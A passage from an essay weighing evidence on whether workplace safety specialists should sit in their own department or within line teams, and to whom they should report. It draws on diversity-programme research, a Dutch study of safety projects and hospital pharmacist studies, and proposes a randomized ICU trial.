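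Some employers made someone responsible for the goal, for example by appointing staff or a committee. Others trained managers to recognize their biases and gave them feedback, or set up mentoring and networks. Assigning responsibility led to the broadest gains, while training and feedback did least. The other programs also worked better where someone was responsible for results.

This is only an analogy to safety. An employer can count its managers every year, but major explosions are too rare to give that kind of feedback. Employers who appointed someone may also have been more committed to begin with. And the finding doesn't favour a separate department over line managers, since a committee drawn from several departments also counts as assigned responsibility. In a later paper, Kim, Kalev and Dobbin argue that task forces succeed because they involve managers in finding solutions, which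 supports the case for integration. The analogy counts mainly against a company that closes its safety office and tells everyone that safety is their job without making anyone specifically responsible for it.

Direct evidence on workplace safety is thinner but points the same way. In 2010, Andrew Hale and several colleagues evaluated 17 safety projects in 29 Dutch companies. The companies had designed the projects themselves, so the researchers had to compare very different mixtures of measures. The successful projects tended to get managers and shop-floor workers talking constructively, motivate line managers, and improve how the company monitored its work and learned from it. Energetic top managers helped, but the energy and creativity of the coordinator, usually a safety professional, mattered most.

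That finding complicates both sides' arguments. The projects worked through line managers, as supporters of integration would expect, but they also relied heavily on one specialist whose job was to keep them going. With 17 projects and no random assignment, we can't tell whether an energetic coordinator caused the success or good companies attract energetic coordinators.

### The comparison still missing

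These studies give reasonable support for having dedicated specialists, and the pharmacist trials support putting them where the decisions happen. The studies provide almost no evidence about whom the specialists should report to. Half of the possible combinations of where specialists work and whom they report to have no studies.

| | Answer to the line manager | Answer to someone else |
|---|---|---|
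| Work beside the line team | None | Pharmacists on rounds, probably; link nurses, in part |
| Work mainly elsewhere | None | SENIC's infection control staff, usually |

The banks don't fit in the table because the index doesn't record the reporting line. The empty column matters most because it represents the arrangement a company usually creates when it folds its safety staff into line teams. Nearly all the hospital evidence also concerns adding specialists. Removing them may not simply reverse the effect, since good habits may last on a ward until the staff who learned them leave. None of the studies compares a specialist who can stop the work with an equally skilled one who can only advise.

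A group of hospitals with pharmacists on rounds in 16 ten-bed intensive care units could fill part of the gap with a randomized trial. The doctor in charge would appraise the pharmacist and set her pay in eight units chosen at random, and the head of pharmacy would do so in the other eight. Reviewers who don't know which units are in which group would then check a year of patient records for preventable harm. If the rate were 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days under the head of pharmacy and 5 under the doctor, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more units, because units differ for many other reasons.

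Even a clear result would apply best to work like prescribing, where following a specialist's advice is easy. The boss's influence probably matters more when the advice would make the team miss its deadline, so a small difference among pharmacists wouldn't show that a refinery or a shuttle program could safely make the same change.
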